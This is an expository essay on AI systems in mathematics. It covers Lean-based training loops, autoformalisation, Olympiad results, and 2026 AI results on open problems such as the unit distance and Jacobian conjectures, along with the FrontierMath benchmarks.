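Buzzard wanted mathematicians to put their subject into Lean for other reasons. *What is the point of computers?* (Buzzard, 2021) compared this with the digitisation of music, which had transformed the music industry. If Lean had a large enough library of definitions, theorems and proofs, researchers could search it for results, get the computer to fill in routine lemmas or find counterexamples, and write papers in which readers could expand the details of any step. Students could find out immediately whether their proofs were right. Mathematicians would have to build the library themselves, because most computer scientists know nothing about subjects such as non-commutative Iwasawa theory.

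He argued that this had become practical because proof assistants now had "tactics", commands that put together many small logical steps. For example, the identity (x + y)(x + 2y)(x + 3y) = x³ + 6x²y + 11xy² + 6y³ is easy to check on paper, but a proof from the basic laws of algebra might take 30 lines, because every regrouping of terms needs its own justification. Lean's "ring" tactic can prove it in one line.

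Buzzard was much more cautious about machines working alone. He promised to eat his hat if a computer, "all by itself", proved any open problem of interest to mainstream pure mathematicians within ten years. As late as February 2025, *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (Buzzard, 2025) called the idea of machines proving deep conjectures by themselves science fiction. In July 2026 he told Fortune that language models might eventually become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had predicted.

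### The training loop

Buzzard had also noted that anyone who explained a proof to Lean would be producing something that AI researchers wanted. Since Lean can check an AI system's proofs without help from a person, the following loop is possible:

1. Take a formal statement that has no formal proof yet.
2. A neural network, the model, proposes a proof, or thousands of different ones.
3. The proof assistant accepts or rejects each attempt.
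4. The accepted proofs join the training data, and training makes the model more likely to take similar steps in similar situations.
5. The improved model tries the statements that it failed to prove before, along with harder ones.

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) explains that the Go program AlphaGo improved in much the same way. During a game, it searched through possible continuations while its network stayed fixed. Between games, the network was retrained on the results of those searches, which made the next search better.

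Suppose that the statement to prove is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The model's first attempt, put into English, is:

1. For some whole number a, either n = 2a or n = 2a + 1.
2. If n = 2a, then n² + n = 2(2a² + a), which is even.
3. If n = 2a + 1, then n² + n = 2(2a² + 2a + 1), which is even.

Lean accepts the first two lines but rejects the third, because its left side is 4a² + 6a + 2 and its right side is 4a² + 4a + 2. Lean accepts a second attempt, which has the same first two lines but has 2(2a² + 3a + 1) on the right side of the third.

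The model learns from the accepted attempt that splitting a problem about evenness into an even case and an odd case is useful. What it should learn from the rejected attempt is less clear. Lean reports which line failed, but the other two lines were good, and the accepted proof uses both. Training that discouraged every step in a failed attempt would discourage those two lines as well. A simple system discards failed attempts.

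With enough attempts, the good steps stand out anyway. Say the model makes 100 attempts. Sixty begin with a tactic that cannot handle squares, and all of them fail. The other forty begin by splitting into cases, and ten succeed, so every accepted proof begins with the split. If training on those proofs taught the model to always begin this way, its success rate would rise from 10% to 25%, even if its algebra did not improve.

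The model learns much less when every attempt fails. Szegedy pointed out that in Go one player nearly always wins, so almost every game provides information, whereas it is very hard to tell how good a failed proof attempt was. Some mathematical searches don't have this problem. Buzzard describes how Adam Wagner used a neural network to look for a counterexample to a conjecture about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. According to the conjecture, two numbers calculated from a graph with n points always add up to at least 1 + √(n − 1), which is about 5.24 for n = 19. A lower total was progress even if it was still above 5.24, and eventually the system found a graph with a total below 5.24.

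The model therefore needs problems it can solve some of the time. If it has a 50% chance of getting each step right, it will complete a 20-step proof about once in a million attempts, and will probably learn nothing from trying. But it will complete a five-step proof about once in 32 attempts. If practice on short proofs raises its chance per step to 80%, it will complete the 20-step proof about once in 87 attempts, and can start learning from that too. A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but in mathematics somebody has to supply a suitable range of problems.

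Early results were modest. In *How will we do mathematics in 2030?*, the string theorist Michael Douglas (2020) likened theorem proving to solitaire and reported that systems trained on 50,000 to 100,000 short lemmas could prove about half of the lemmas held back for testing. An older method that relied much less on learning did about as well. Buzzard had heard a similar figure, 56%, at the 2019 conference, and wanted to know whether the theorems proved included any hard ones or all had two-line proofs.

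### How autoformalisation supplies the problems

In 2019 the largest formal libraries held some tens of thousands of theorems each and had taken enormous effort to build. Szegedy estimated that the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture took more than 20 person-years. In November 2025, He (2025) estimated in *Mathematics* that still only millions of lines of Lean existed, whereas a reliable language model typically needs billions of lines to learn from. Textbooks and journals contain far more mathematics, but in ordinary language. Autoformalisation would turn it into formal statements for the loop to work on.

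A system could also make up its own problems, but Szegedy saw two difficulties. Nobody knew how to steer a search towards interesting theorems, and a machine that developed its own web of definitions would produce something like "alien mathematics" that people would struggle to decipher, which is very close to Ruelle's impenetrable theorems. If the machine practised on human mathematics, it would have a supply of problems that people had found interesting, and people could talk to it about the results.

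He also expected proving and translating to improve each other. Published proofs skip steps, and a better prover can fill in larger gaps, which makes more of the literature usable. A better translator gives the prover more to train on.

A mistranslation can affect the prover and the translator differently. Suppose the system translates "n² + n is even for every n" as "there is an n for which n² + n is even". The new statement is true and has a trivial proof, since n = 0 works. That proof is valid and can still be useful practice for the prover. But if the system treats the proof as a sign that the translation was right, it will train its translator on a mistake. Szegedy feared that this could lead to worse and worse translations.

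Other mistakes produce statements that nobody can prove. When Lean subtracts natural numbers it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this might write that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers a and b, which is false in Lean because (3 − 5) + 5 is 5, not 3. The prover could waste a lot of time on such statements, though it can discard some by proving them false.

Szegedy thought that direct translation was too brittle to work. He proposed that a network look at a picture of a page and predict roughly where the formal version of each statement would lie in an abstract space, where statements with similar meanings are close together. A second network would derive new theorems from known ones, aiming for those points. Three years later, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, showed that he had been too pessimistic. To the researchers'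 surprise, language models translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. A translator that gets about three in four statements wrong is almost useless to a mathematician checking a paper, but the loop can still work with it.

The translators have since got much better. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, a January 2026 paper, describes an experiment inspired by colleagues' success with general-purpose coding agents. Its author had estimated in 2014 that autoformalisation would take 25 years to become usable. But according to slides from the Topos Institute (2026), people still checked and corrected the translations behind the progress of 2025. The first of four challenges the slides list for large-scale translation is whether the formal version matches the original.

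### A mechanism for a singularity, and its limits

Good's intelligence explosion required a machine that could design a better machine, and in 1965 nobody knew how to build one. The training loop is more concrete, because all its parts exist and anyone with enough computers can run it. The abstract of a Princeton talk, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, raises the question of whether AI systems can exceed the human experts who provided their training data. A model that only imitates human proofs might not. The loop could produce one that does, because it also rewards proofs no human would have thought of, as long as Lean accepts them, and no person has to read each one. Szegedy, by then at Morph Labs, was still making this case in 2025. On the TWIML AI podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he argued that data a machine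 can verify could train models to surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

None of this guarantees a singularity. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete a 200-step proof about once in 24 billion billion attempts. It would have to become far more reliable, or learn to divide long proofs into lemmas and prove them separately. The problems might also get harder faster than the model improves.

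Lean also checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the formal statement matches what somebody meant or whether the theorem is interesting. Douglas pointed out that generating new true statements is trivial and "not mathematics". As long as the problems come from human textbooks, their writers have already judged what is worth proving, but a machine that had solved all of them would need another way to judge this.

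Asvin G. is more concerned about new concepts. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Failed arrangements reveal almost nothing about whether another might work. But the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. The original problem does not include the idea of using colours, so somebody has to think of it. Asvin G. thinks this step is out of reach for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learns from Lean, because it works within a fixed framework.

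That seems too strong. Lean lets users define new things, and the colour of a square depends only on whether its row and column numbers have an even sum. A system that can write formulas can write that one, and the loop will reward it if it leads to a proof. The real weakness is that the loop gives no extra reward for an illuminating definition, so colouring would earn the same reward as a clumsy trick that works only for this board.

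The loop doesn't require readable proofs either. In 2020 Mario Carneiro automatically converted a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, from another proof assistant into Lean. The result was tens of thousands of lines of basic logic, which Lean accepted. But Buzzard found that a human reader could learn nothing from it except that the theorem was true. He thought the first proofs computers wrote by themselves might all look like this.

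### Proofs in ordinary prose

Language models can also write proofs the way mathematicians do, in words and symbols, without a proof assistant. For the small problem above, a model might write that n² + n = n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. A person would accept this immediately. The model doesn't need a formal library or a translation of the problem, and it can use any mathematics in its training data.

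But nothing checks its steps automatically. Developers can still run a version of the loop on problems with a known final answer, by rewarding the model when it gets that answer. For example, they might ask how many whole numbers n from 1 to 100 make n² + n divisible by 4, where the correct answer is 50. A model might reason that n² + n is always even and that half of all even numbers are divisible by 4, so the answer is half of 100. This reasoning is flawed, because numbers of the form n² + n need not be divisible by 4 as often as even numbers in general, but the model would still get its reward. For divisibility by 8, the same reasoning gives 25, but the correct answer is 24.

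A proof has no final answer to compare, so somebody has to read it. In a competition, experts award marks for complete solutions and for partial progress. Developers can also use another language model as the marker, which is much cheaper, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Human markers make mistakes too, and a long, fluent argument with one subtle gap can take an expert many hours to assess. Writing a proof in Lean takes extra work, but it allows a much more reliable check of whether each step follows.

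### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad served as a public test for both kinds of system. Contestants get three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each. Every problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42.

Geometry was the first area of Olympiad mathematics in which a machine nearly matched gold medallists. In January 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems within the normal time limit, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9, according to IFLScience. One program derived everything it could from the facts about a diagram, and when it got stuck, a language model suggested an extra point or line to draw. Fortune (2024) reported that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of Olympiad geometry problems, up from 53% for the original.

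That summer AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof attempted the whole paper. AlphaProof was a full-scale version of the training loop. Google DeepMind had trained it on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* notes, however, that people translated the Olympiad problems by hand. Together the two systems got full marks on four problems and scored 28, one point short of gold. A human with that score would have earned a silver medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof needed up to three days. A contestant working that slowly would have scored much less. Google DeepMind asked Joseph Myers, who had chaired that year's problem selection committee, and Timothy Gowers to mark the solutions.

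In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its solutions in ordinary language within the time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked them. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental language model working under the same time limit. The Olympiad did not certify that score because OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to mark the solutions, but the company published the proofs.

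| Year | System | Solved | Score | Time | Form of proof | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 | 28 | Up to three days | Formal | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 5 of 6 | 35 | Within the limit | Prose | Olympiad coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 5 of 6 | 35 | Within the limit | Prose | Three former medallists |

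All three problems that defeated the systems over the two years were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. In a single year the companies had gone from hand-translated problems and days of computing to ordinary language and the normal time limit. Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model reached gold without writing formal proofs, so Szegedy's method was not the only one that worked. It did work for the company Harmonic, whose system Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. The other two systems may still have learned through repeated attempts and rewards with a less reliable checker, but Google and OpenAI revealed little about the training. Buzzard complained to Live Science that AI companies write a blog post, try to go viral and never write the paper. He also thought that no AI system had yet told mathematicians anything interesting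 that they didn't already know.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more impressed but warned against reading too much into the medals. In remarks that Willison (2025) posted on 21 July, Litt said that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He suspected that AI systems would struggle with long-term planning, consistency over long pieces of work, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He allowed that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear, or might already have.

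The comparison of times is weaker than it looks. Litt himself told Epoch AI that solving time is not a great measure of difficulty, and that a professional mathematician might take longer than a contestant on many Olympiad problems. Unclear rewards seem more important. An Olympiad contestant knows that every problem has a fairly short solution using school mathematics, because the organisers choose such problems. A researcher may spend a year trying to prove a false statement, or prove a true one that nobody cares about.

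Over the following year, AI systems attempted unsolved problems, which tested whether Litt's caution was justified. By May 2026, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, was telling Castelvecchi (2026) that only a year earlier people had thought there might be "some fundamental obstruction" to language models going beyond their training data.

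## AI results on research problems, January to early September 2026

Open problems, unlike Olympiad problems, have no answer known in advance, so someone has to check whether an AI system's answer is right and whether a person had already published it. It can also be hard to tell how much of the work people did.

Many of the first attempts were on problems that Paul Erdős left behind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started listing them on a website in early 2023 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). By February 2026 the list had 1,179 entries, and Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that language models had helped solve a number of minor ones.

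Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that mathematicians could at first laugh these solutions off, because in many cases the model had found an answer that was already in the literature or that followed very easily from known results. (A problem counts as open on such a list if the people who keep it don't know of a solution, even if someone has found one.) By May mathematicians were less dismissive, because models had also become good at spotting easy arguments that everybody had missed.

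### First Proof

In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to get AI models to solve ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen questions that were unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine reports that the models solved more than half, with varying levels of autonomy. The best publicly available models had solved only two when the organisers tested them beforehand. Outsiders who linked several models together to check each other's work solved one more. Google and OpenAI solved eight, at least in part, and may have used better models than the public had.

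eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's staff did not suggest proof strategies, but that experts reviewed the model's answers and asked it to expand on some of them. That is real help, because an expert who can tell which draft is worth pursuing has already done some of the checking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the week a "chaotic sprint" and said the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

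First Proof has one advantage over most later results, which is that the number of questions is publicly known. Daniel Litt, who had warned against reading too much into the Olympiad medals, wrote after analysing the results that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

### Gowers's experiment with GPT-5.5 Pro

Around the end of April Gowers gave GPT-5.5 Pro some questions about sumsets from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. The sumset of a set of whole numbers consists of all the sums of two of its members, where the two may be the same. The sumset of {0, 1, 2} is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, which has five members, and the sumset of {0, 1, 3} is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, which has six. No other sizes are possible for a set with three members. For a set with k members, every size from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2 is possible, and Nathanson had shown that sets of k numbers chosen from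 0 to 2^k − 1 are enough to achieve all of them. He asked whether a smaller range would do.

The model took 17 minutes to find a construction whose range grows only like k², which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Nathanson had in effect built his sets from powers of 2, because no two pairs of them have the same sum. The ten powers from 1 to 512 have this property, but so do the ten numbers 0, 1, 6, 10, 23, 26, 34, 41, 53 and 55, the largest of which is only 55. Mathematicians already knew how to find compact sets like this, and the model used one in place of the powers of 2.

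Gowers then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already found a bound that grew exponentially with k. The model first lowered it somewhat, which Rajagopal considered a routine modification of his own work, and then reduced it to a fixed power of k. Rajagopal calculated that power as 10h³, which is 270 for h = 3, though as far as anyone knows the right power in that case could be 3. The work took the model just under two hours, two thirds of which it spent writing up the results. Rajagopal read the proof and said it was almost certainly correct. He said he would have been very proud to have the main idea after a week or two of thought, and Gowers compared the result to a perfectly reasonable chapter of a PhD in combinatorics.

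Gowers wrote that his mathematical input was zero, which seems right. But Rajagopal, through Gowers, had asked the model whether any sets of much smaller numbers behaved like his sets of exponentially large ones. Rajagopal had no idea whether such sets existed, but it was the right question, and the model also had his paper to build on. So the experiment shows how quickly a model can extend an expert's work when the expert has helped work out what to ask. Gowers was also unsure how much of this applied outside combinatorics. Mathematicians in combinatorics usually start with a question and reason back from it, but in some other fields they start with some related ideas and see where they lead. He didn't know whether models could tell the interesting observations from the dull ones in that kind of work.

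### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in a plane, can be exactly 1 apart. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved his conjecture about the answer.

Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid, with neighbours 1 apart, give 12 pairs of points at distance 1, two in each row and two in each column. Another arrangement of nine points gives 18. It consists of three copies of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, shifted without rotation so that each set of matching corners forms an equilateral triangle of the same size but tilted differently. Each point is then 1 away from two points in its own copy and from one in each of the other copies, which makes 9 × 4/2 = 18 pairs.

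When n is large, we can get more pairs at distance 1 from a grid by choosing which distance to call 1. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but eight at distance √5, a knight's move away. If we shrink the grid until √5 becomes 1, every knight's move has length 1. The table gives the number of pairs at four distances.

| Distance before shrinking | Directions | 3 × 3 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 100 × 100 grid |
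|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 112 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 8 | 8 | 168 | 38,808 |
| √65 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 72,144 |
| √1105 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 98,176 |

The numbers 5, 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and each extra such prime doubles the number of directions. But longer steps need a bigger grid, so the number of pairs per point rises very slowly. Erdős showed that a grid can give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The extra exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum is less than n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. He could prove only that the maximum is at most about n^(3/2), because two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this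 bound to about n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model proved that the conjecture is false. For some fixed δ above zero there are infinitely many values of n for which n points can have at least n^(1+δ) pairs. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Treat the points of the plane as complex numbers. The points of Erdős's grid are then the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. In this system 5 factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length exactly 1. Each further prime that splits like this offers another choice of factor, and the choices multiply.
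2. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system. The model kept the primes fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of larger and larger number systems. A suitable prime splits into more and more factors as the system grows, so the number of steps of length 1 keeps growing too.
3. Each system forms a regular grid in a space with many dimensions. Take the grid points in a bounded region of that space and project them onto the plane. The model chose systems in which a step that has length 1 in the plane also has length 1 in every other projection of this kind, so a step from a point well inside the region never leaves it.
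4. If f measures the size of the system, there are at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least the number of points to the power log B/log A, which stays above 1 however large f becomes. With A = 100 and B = 110, for example, the power would be about 1.02.

Making B larger than A is the hard part, because larger number systems usually have properties that cancel the gain. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to build infinite towers of number systems in which those properties stay under control, but hardly anyone had thought these towers could be relevant to points in a plane.

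The gain is tiny. The short proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−38, so n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits for n^δ to reach 2. Will Sawin of Princeton improved δ to 0.014, which lowers the required n to about 3 × 10^21. An arrangement of that many points is still too large to draw, but the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit.

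### How mathematicians checked the proof, and why they had missed it

According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, another OpenAI system. OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Nine mathematicians, including Litt, Gowers, Bloom and Jacob Tsimerman, then wrote the shorter and somewhat more general version. In June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formal proof in Lean. The blog post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* explains that this required class field theory, a large body of early twentieth-century number theory. Its author had considered formalising all of that theory a fantasy as recently as 2025.

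Noga Alon thought every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had worked on the problem at some point. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, without hesitation. Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Kevin Buzzard had said he would eat his hat if a computer proved an interesting open problem all by itself, and this result seems to meet that condition.

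Bloom suggested that people had missed the counterexample because finding it required four unlikely things: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove a statement that Erdős firmly believed, persisting with other number systems, and knowing the relevant parts of class field theory. Sawin pointed out that the natural way to generalise the grid was also misleading, because picking another number system and taking more and more of its points only gives Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks. Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found that prospect "very scary" and made no progress. The model's recorded reasoning contains far more attempts to refute the conjecture than to prove it.

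Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. To explain his relief, he proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can try all 2^k possibilities, so ten missing bits take about a thousand attempts and forty take about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" is nominally one bit, but counts for more because it was so unexpected. Another hint would be to try a sequence of growing number systems. Gowers guessed that the whole series was fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, which introduced several surprising ideas.

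The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood similarly believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had set out to look for one a month earlier and had spent as much time on it as they did on the AI's proof. That is plausible, but deciding where to look is a large part of research, and she agreed that nobody had had any particular reason to assemble those experts.

The result does not seem to have been a fluke of one model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents work on a problem together. After OpenAI's announcement, its developers ran it on the unit distance problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds, the system had written a 22-page draft built around the same central idea. However, the developers already knew the problem was worth trying.

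### The Jacobian conjecture

In July an AI system helped to refute another famous conjecture, with a counterexample short enough to print. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. An example is the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches area or volume near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere. In the example, the reverse map sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

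On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a map that sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points.

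Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first polynomial is then (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the second is also 0. The determinant takes longer to work out, but the calculation is routine.

Finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Terence Tao notes that the polynomials have degree seven, so their Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant one must be zero. This gives 1,329 equations (the post has 1,299, apparently a slip) in only 360 unknowns, the coefficients of the three degree-seven polynomials. If each unknown could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would still be about 10^172 maps to try,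 and they would not include this one, which has larger coefficients.

Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. This account leaves unclear how much people steered the model, but the mathematics is not in doubt. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day after the announcement. The conjecture is false in three or more dimensions and still open in two.

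People soon worked out why the example exists. Tao's version starts with a map that multiplies a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three different inputs, because L can be any of the three factors and Q the product of the other two. But a small change to a cubic moves its roots only slightly. So if L and Q share no root and a convention fixes their scale, knowing roughly which root belongs to L is enough to recover both. The map is therefore reversible near each such input but not overall. The last step is to cut the map down to three input numbers and three output numbers, and one way of doing this works. Tao calls this step a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

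People understood both this result and the unit distance proof within weeks, and simplified the latter, so neither resembles the impenetrable mathematics that Ruelle feared.

### Ten problems at once

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents them as results on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Human Progress quotes a more careful version of the announcement, in which each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on" an open problem. The results cover fields including group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography.

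An unreleased version of OpenAI's model Astra produced the results. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the arguments in Lean. OpenAI has published the formal versions, so anyone can rerun the Lean check, but someone independent still has to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems. Gowers evidently believed the results were genuine and called them extraordinarily impressive.

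One of the ten concerns n points, with every pair joined by a line in one of k colours. If n is large enough, some three points must form a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. Six points are enough with two colours, and 17 with three. Such triangles can be avoided with 2^k points if each point has a different string of k zeros and ones, and each line is coloured according to the first position in which its two strings differ. Three strings can't all differ from each other in the same position, because there are only two digits. Mathematicians had replaced the 2 with larger numbers, but they didn't know whether the number of points needed to force a triangle grows faster than c^k for every fixed c. OpenAI's result is that it does. Gowers had once worked on this problem and did not necessarily expect to see it solved in his lifetime.

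Another result is the first example of a non-sofic group. A group is an algebraic system, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly speaking, it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as we like. Until then, every group that anyone had managed to test was sofic.

### Counterexamples and search

On 12 August Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all of the most famous problems that language models had solved were conjectures they had disproved by counterexample, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. He wrote that models can also prove difficult statements, but that the strongest theorems they had proved were mostly not at the level of their strongest counterexamples.

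Gowers doubts that models have any special affinity for counterexamples, partly because it is surprisingly hard to say what counts as one. He would call OpenAI's non-sofic group an example, since few experts firmly believed that every group was sofic. Ordinary proofs also involve searching for things. A mathematician who wants to prove a statement by induction may have to find a stronger statement for which the induction works. Gowers's explanation is that models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and make a great many failed attempts, which suits some ways of finding examples, such as going through a stock of standard ones or picking one at random.

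Other methods require a sense of whether one is making progress, which Gowers calls a "nose". One is to start by assuming almost nothing about the object and add requirements as the argument needs them. In his experience, GPT-5.6 Pro did not yet have much of a nose. It would often report that it had failed to answer his question but had reduced it to a narrower one. He found this encouraging at first, but not after it had happened five times without obvious progress. He thought the skill might be slow to develop because published proofs leave out the dead ends, and a machine that can quickly explore thousands of them has little need to learn to avoid them. But speed is a poor substitute for a nose when a solution is many steps away, because every extra step multiplies the number of sequences to try.

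If Gowers is right, AI systems may have solved several famous problems because those problems suited search, so these successes are weak evidence that the systems are better than people at solving posed problems in general. Schneier on Security similarly sorts the AI results of 2026 into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Gowers adds that models are so fast that they would already have produced a flood of results if they were better than all humans at all of mathematics. But search is a legitimate way to do mathematics, and specialists had tried for decades to settle the unit distance problem. Models already seem to have an advantage on problems that suit search, and if people could compete only on other kinds, the world would be very different from that of 2025.

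Gowers expects models to close this gap, probably quite soon. He would be convinced they had done so if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about how many points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered, and a flurry of further results followed. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that if a model produced such a proof, people would argue about whether the method had already been in the training data.

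### Failed attempts and fixed lists

Companies seldom publish their failures. OpenAI said that it found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but it didn't say how many problems were in the collection or how many the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) noticed the same omission in August. He also took OpenAI to mean that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems. But the statement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of finding all ten solutions. Both figures are low, but neither appears to cover problems that the model tried and failed to solve.

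The undisclosed number of problems attempted matters a great deal, because a company could make the same announcement whether its model solved ten problems out of 20, which would be astonishing, or ten out of 2,000. Wood added that people also don't see all the times an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like the unit distance proof an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. That is a fair description, because the results show that such contributions are possible but not how often they happen. Everyday experience was less dramatic. In notes dated August, the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) thought 2026 was the year in which models began to help his mathematical understanding on balance, though the effect was still relatively small.

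Benchmarks avoid part of this problem because every failure counts. The research institute Epoch AI runs one called FrontierMath and describes its hardest part, Tier 4, as research-level mathematics. The problems are unpublished, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a corrected set of 43, which Epoch released in June 2026 as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, the released version of OpenAI's model, had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

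The two scores are not strictly comparable because the problems changed, but errors cannot explain most of the rise. Even if the answer key had been wrong for 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%. The benchmark's more serious limitation is that someone already knew the answers, and a model can get a right answer without being able to prove it.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched on 1 September (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026), removes both limitations. Bloom chose its 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 on his website that were still open in August (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help. Epoch tested five systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

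Solving two of the 68 open problems is a real achievement, and this time the 66 unsolved ones are public too. But the 3% success rate doesn't show how often Astra would solve an open problem picked at random, because Bloom chose difficult problems and AI systems had already spent months working through his list, solving most of the ones that suited them. The unit distance problem, for example, could not be in the set because a model had solved it in May. Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder. OpenAI's original proof would have scored nothing until somebody formalised it, more than a month after the announcement.

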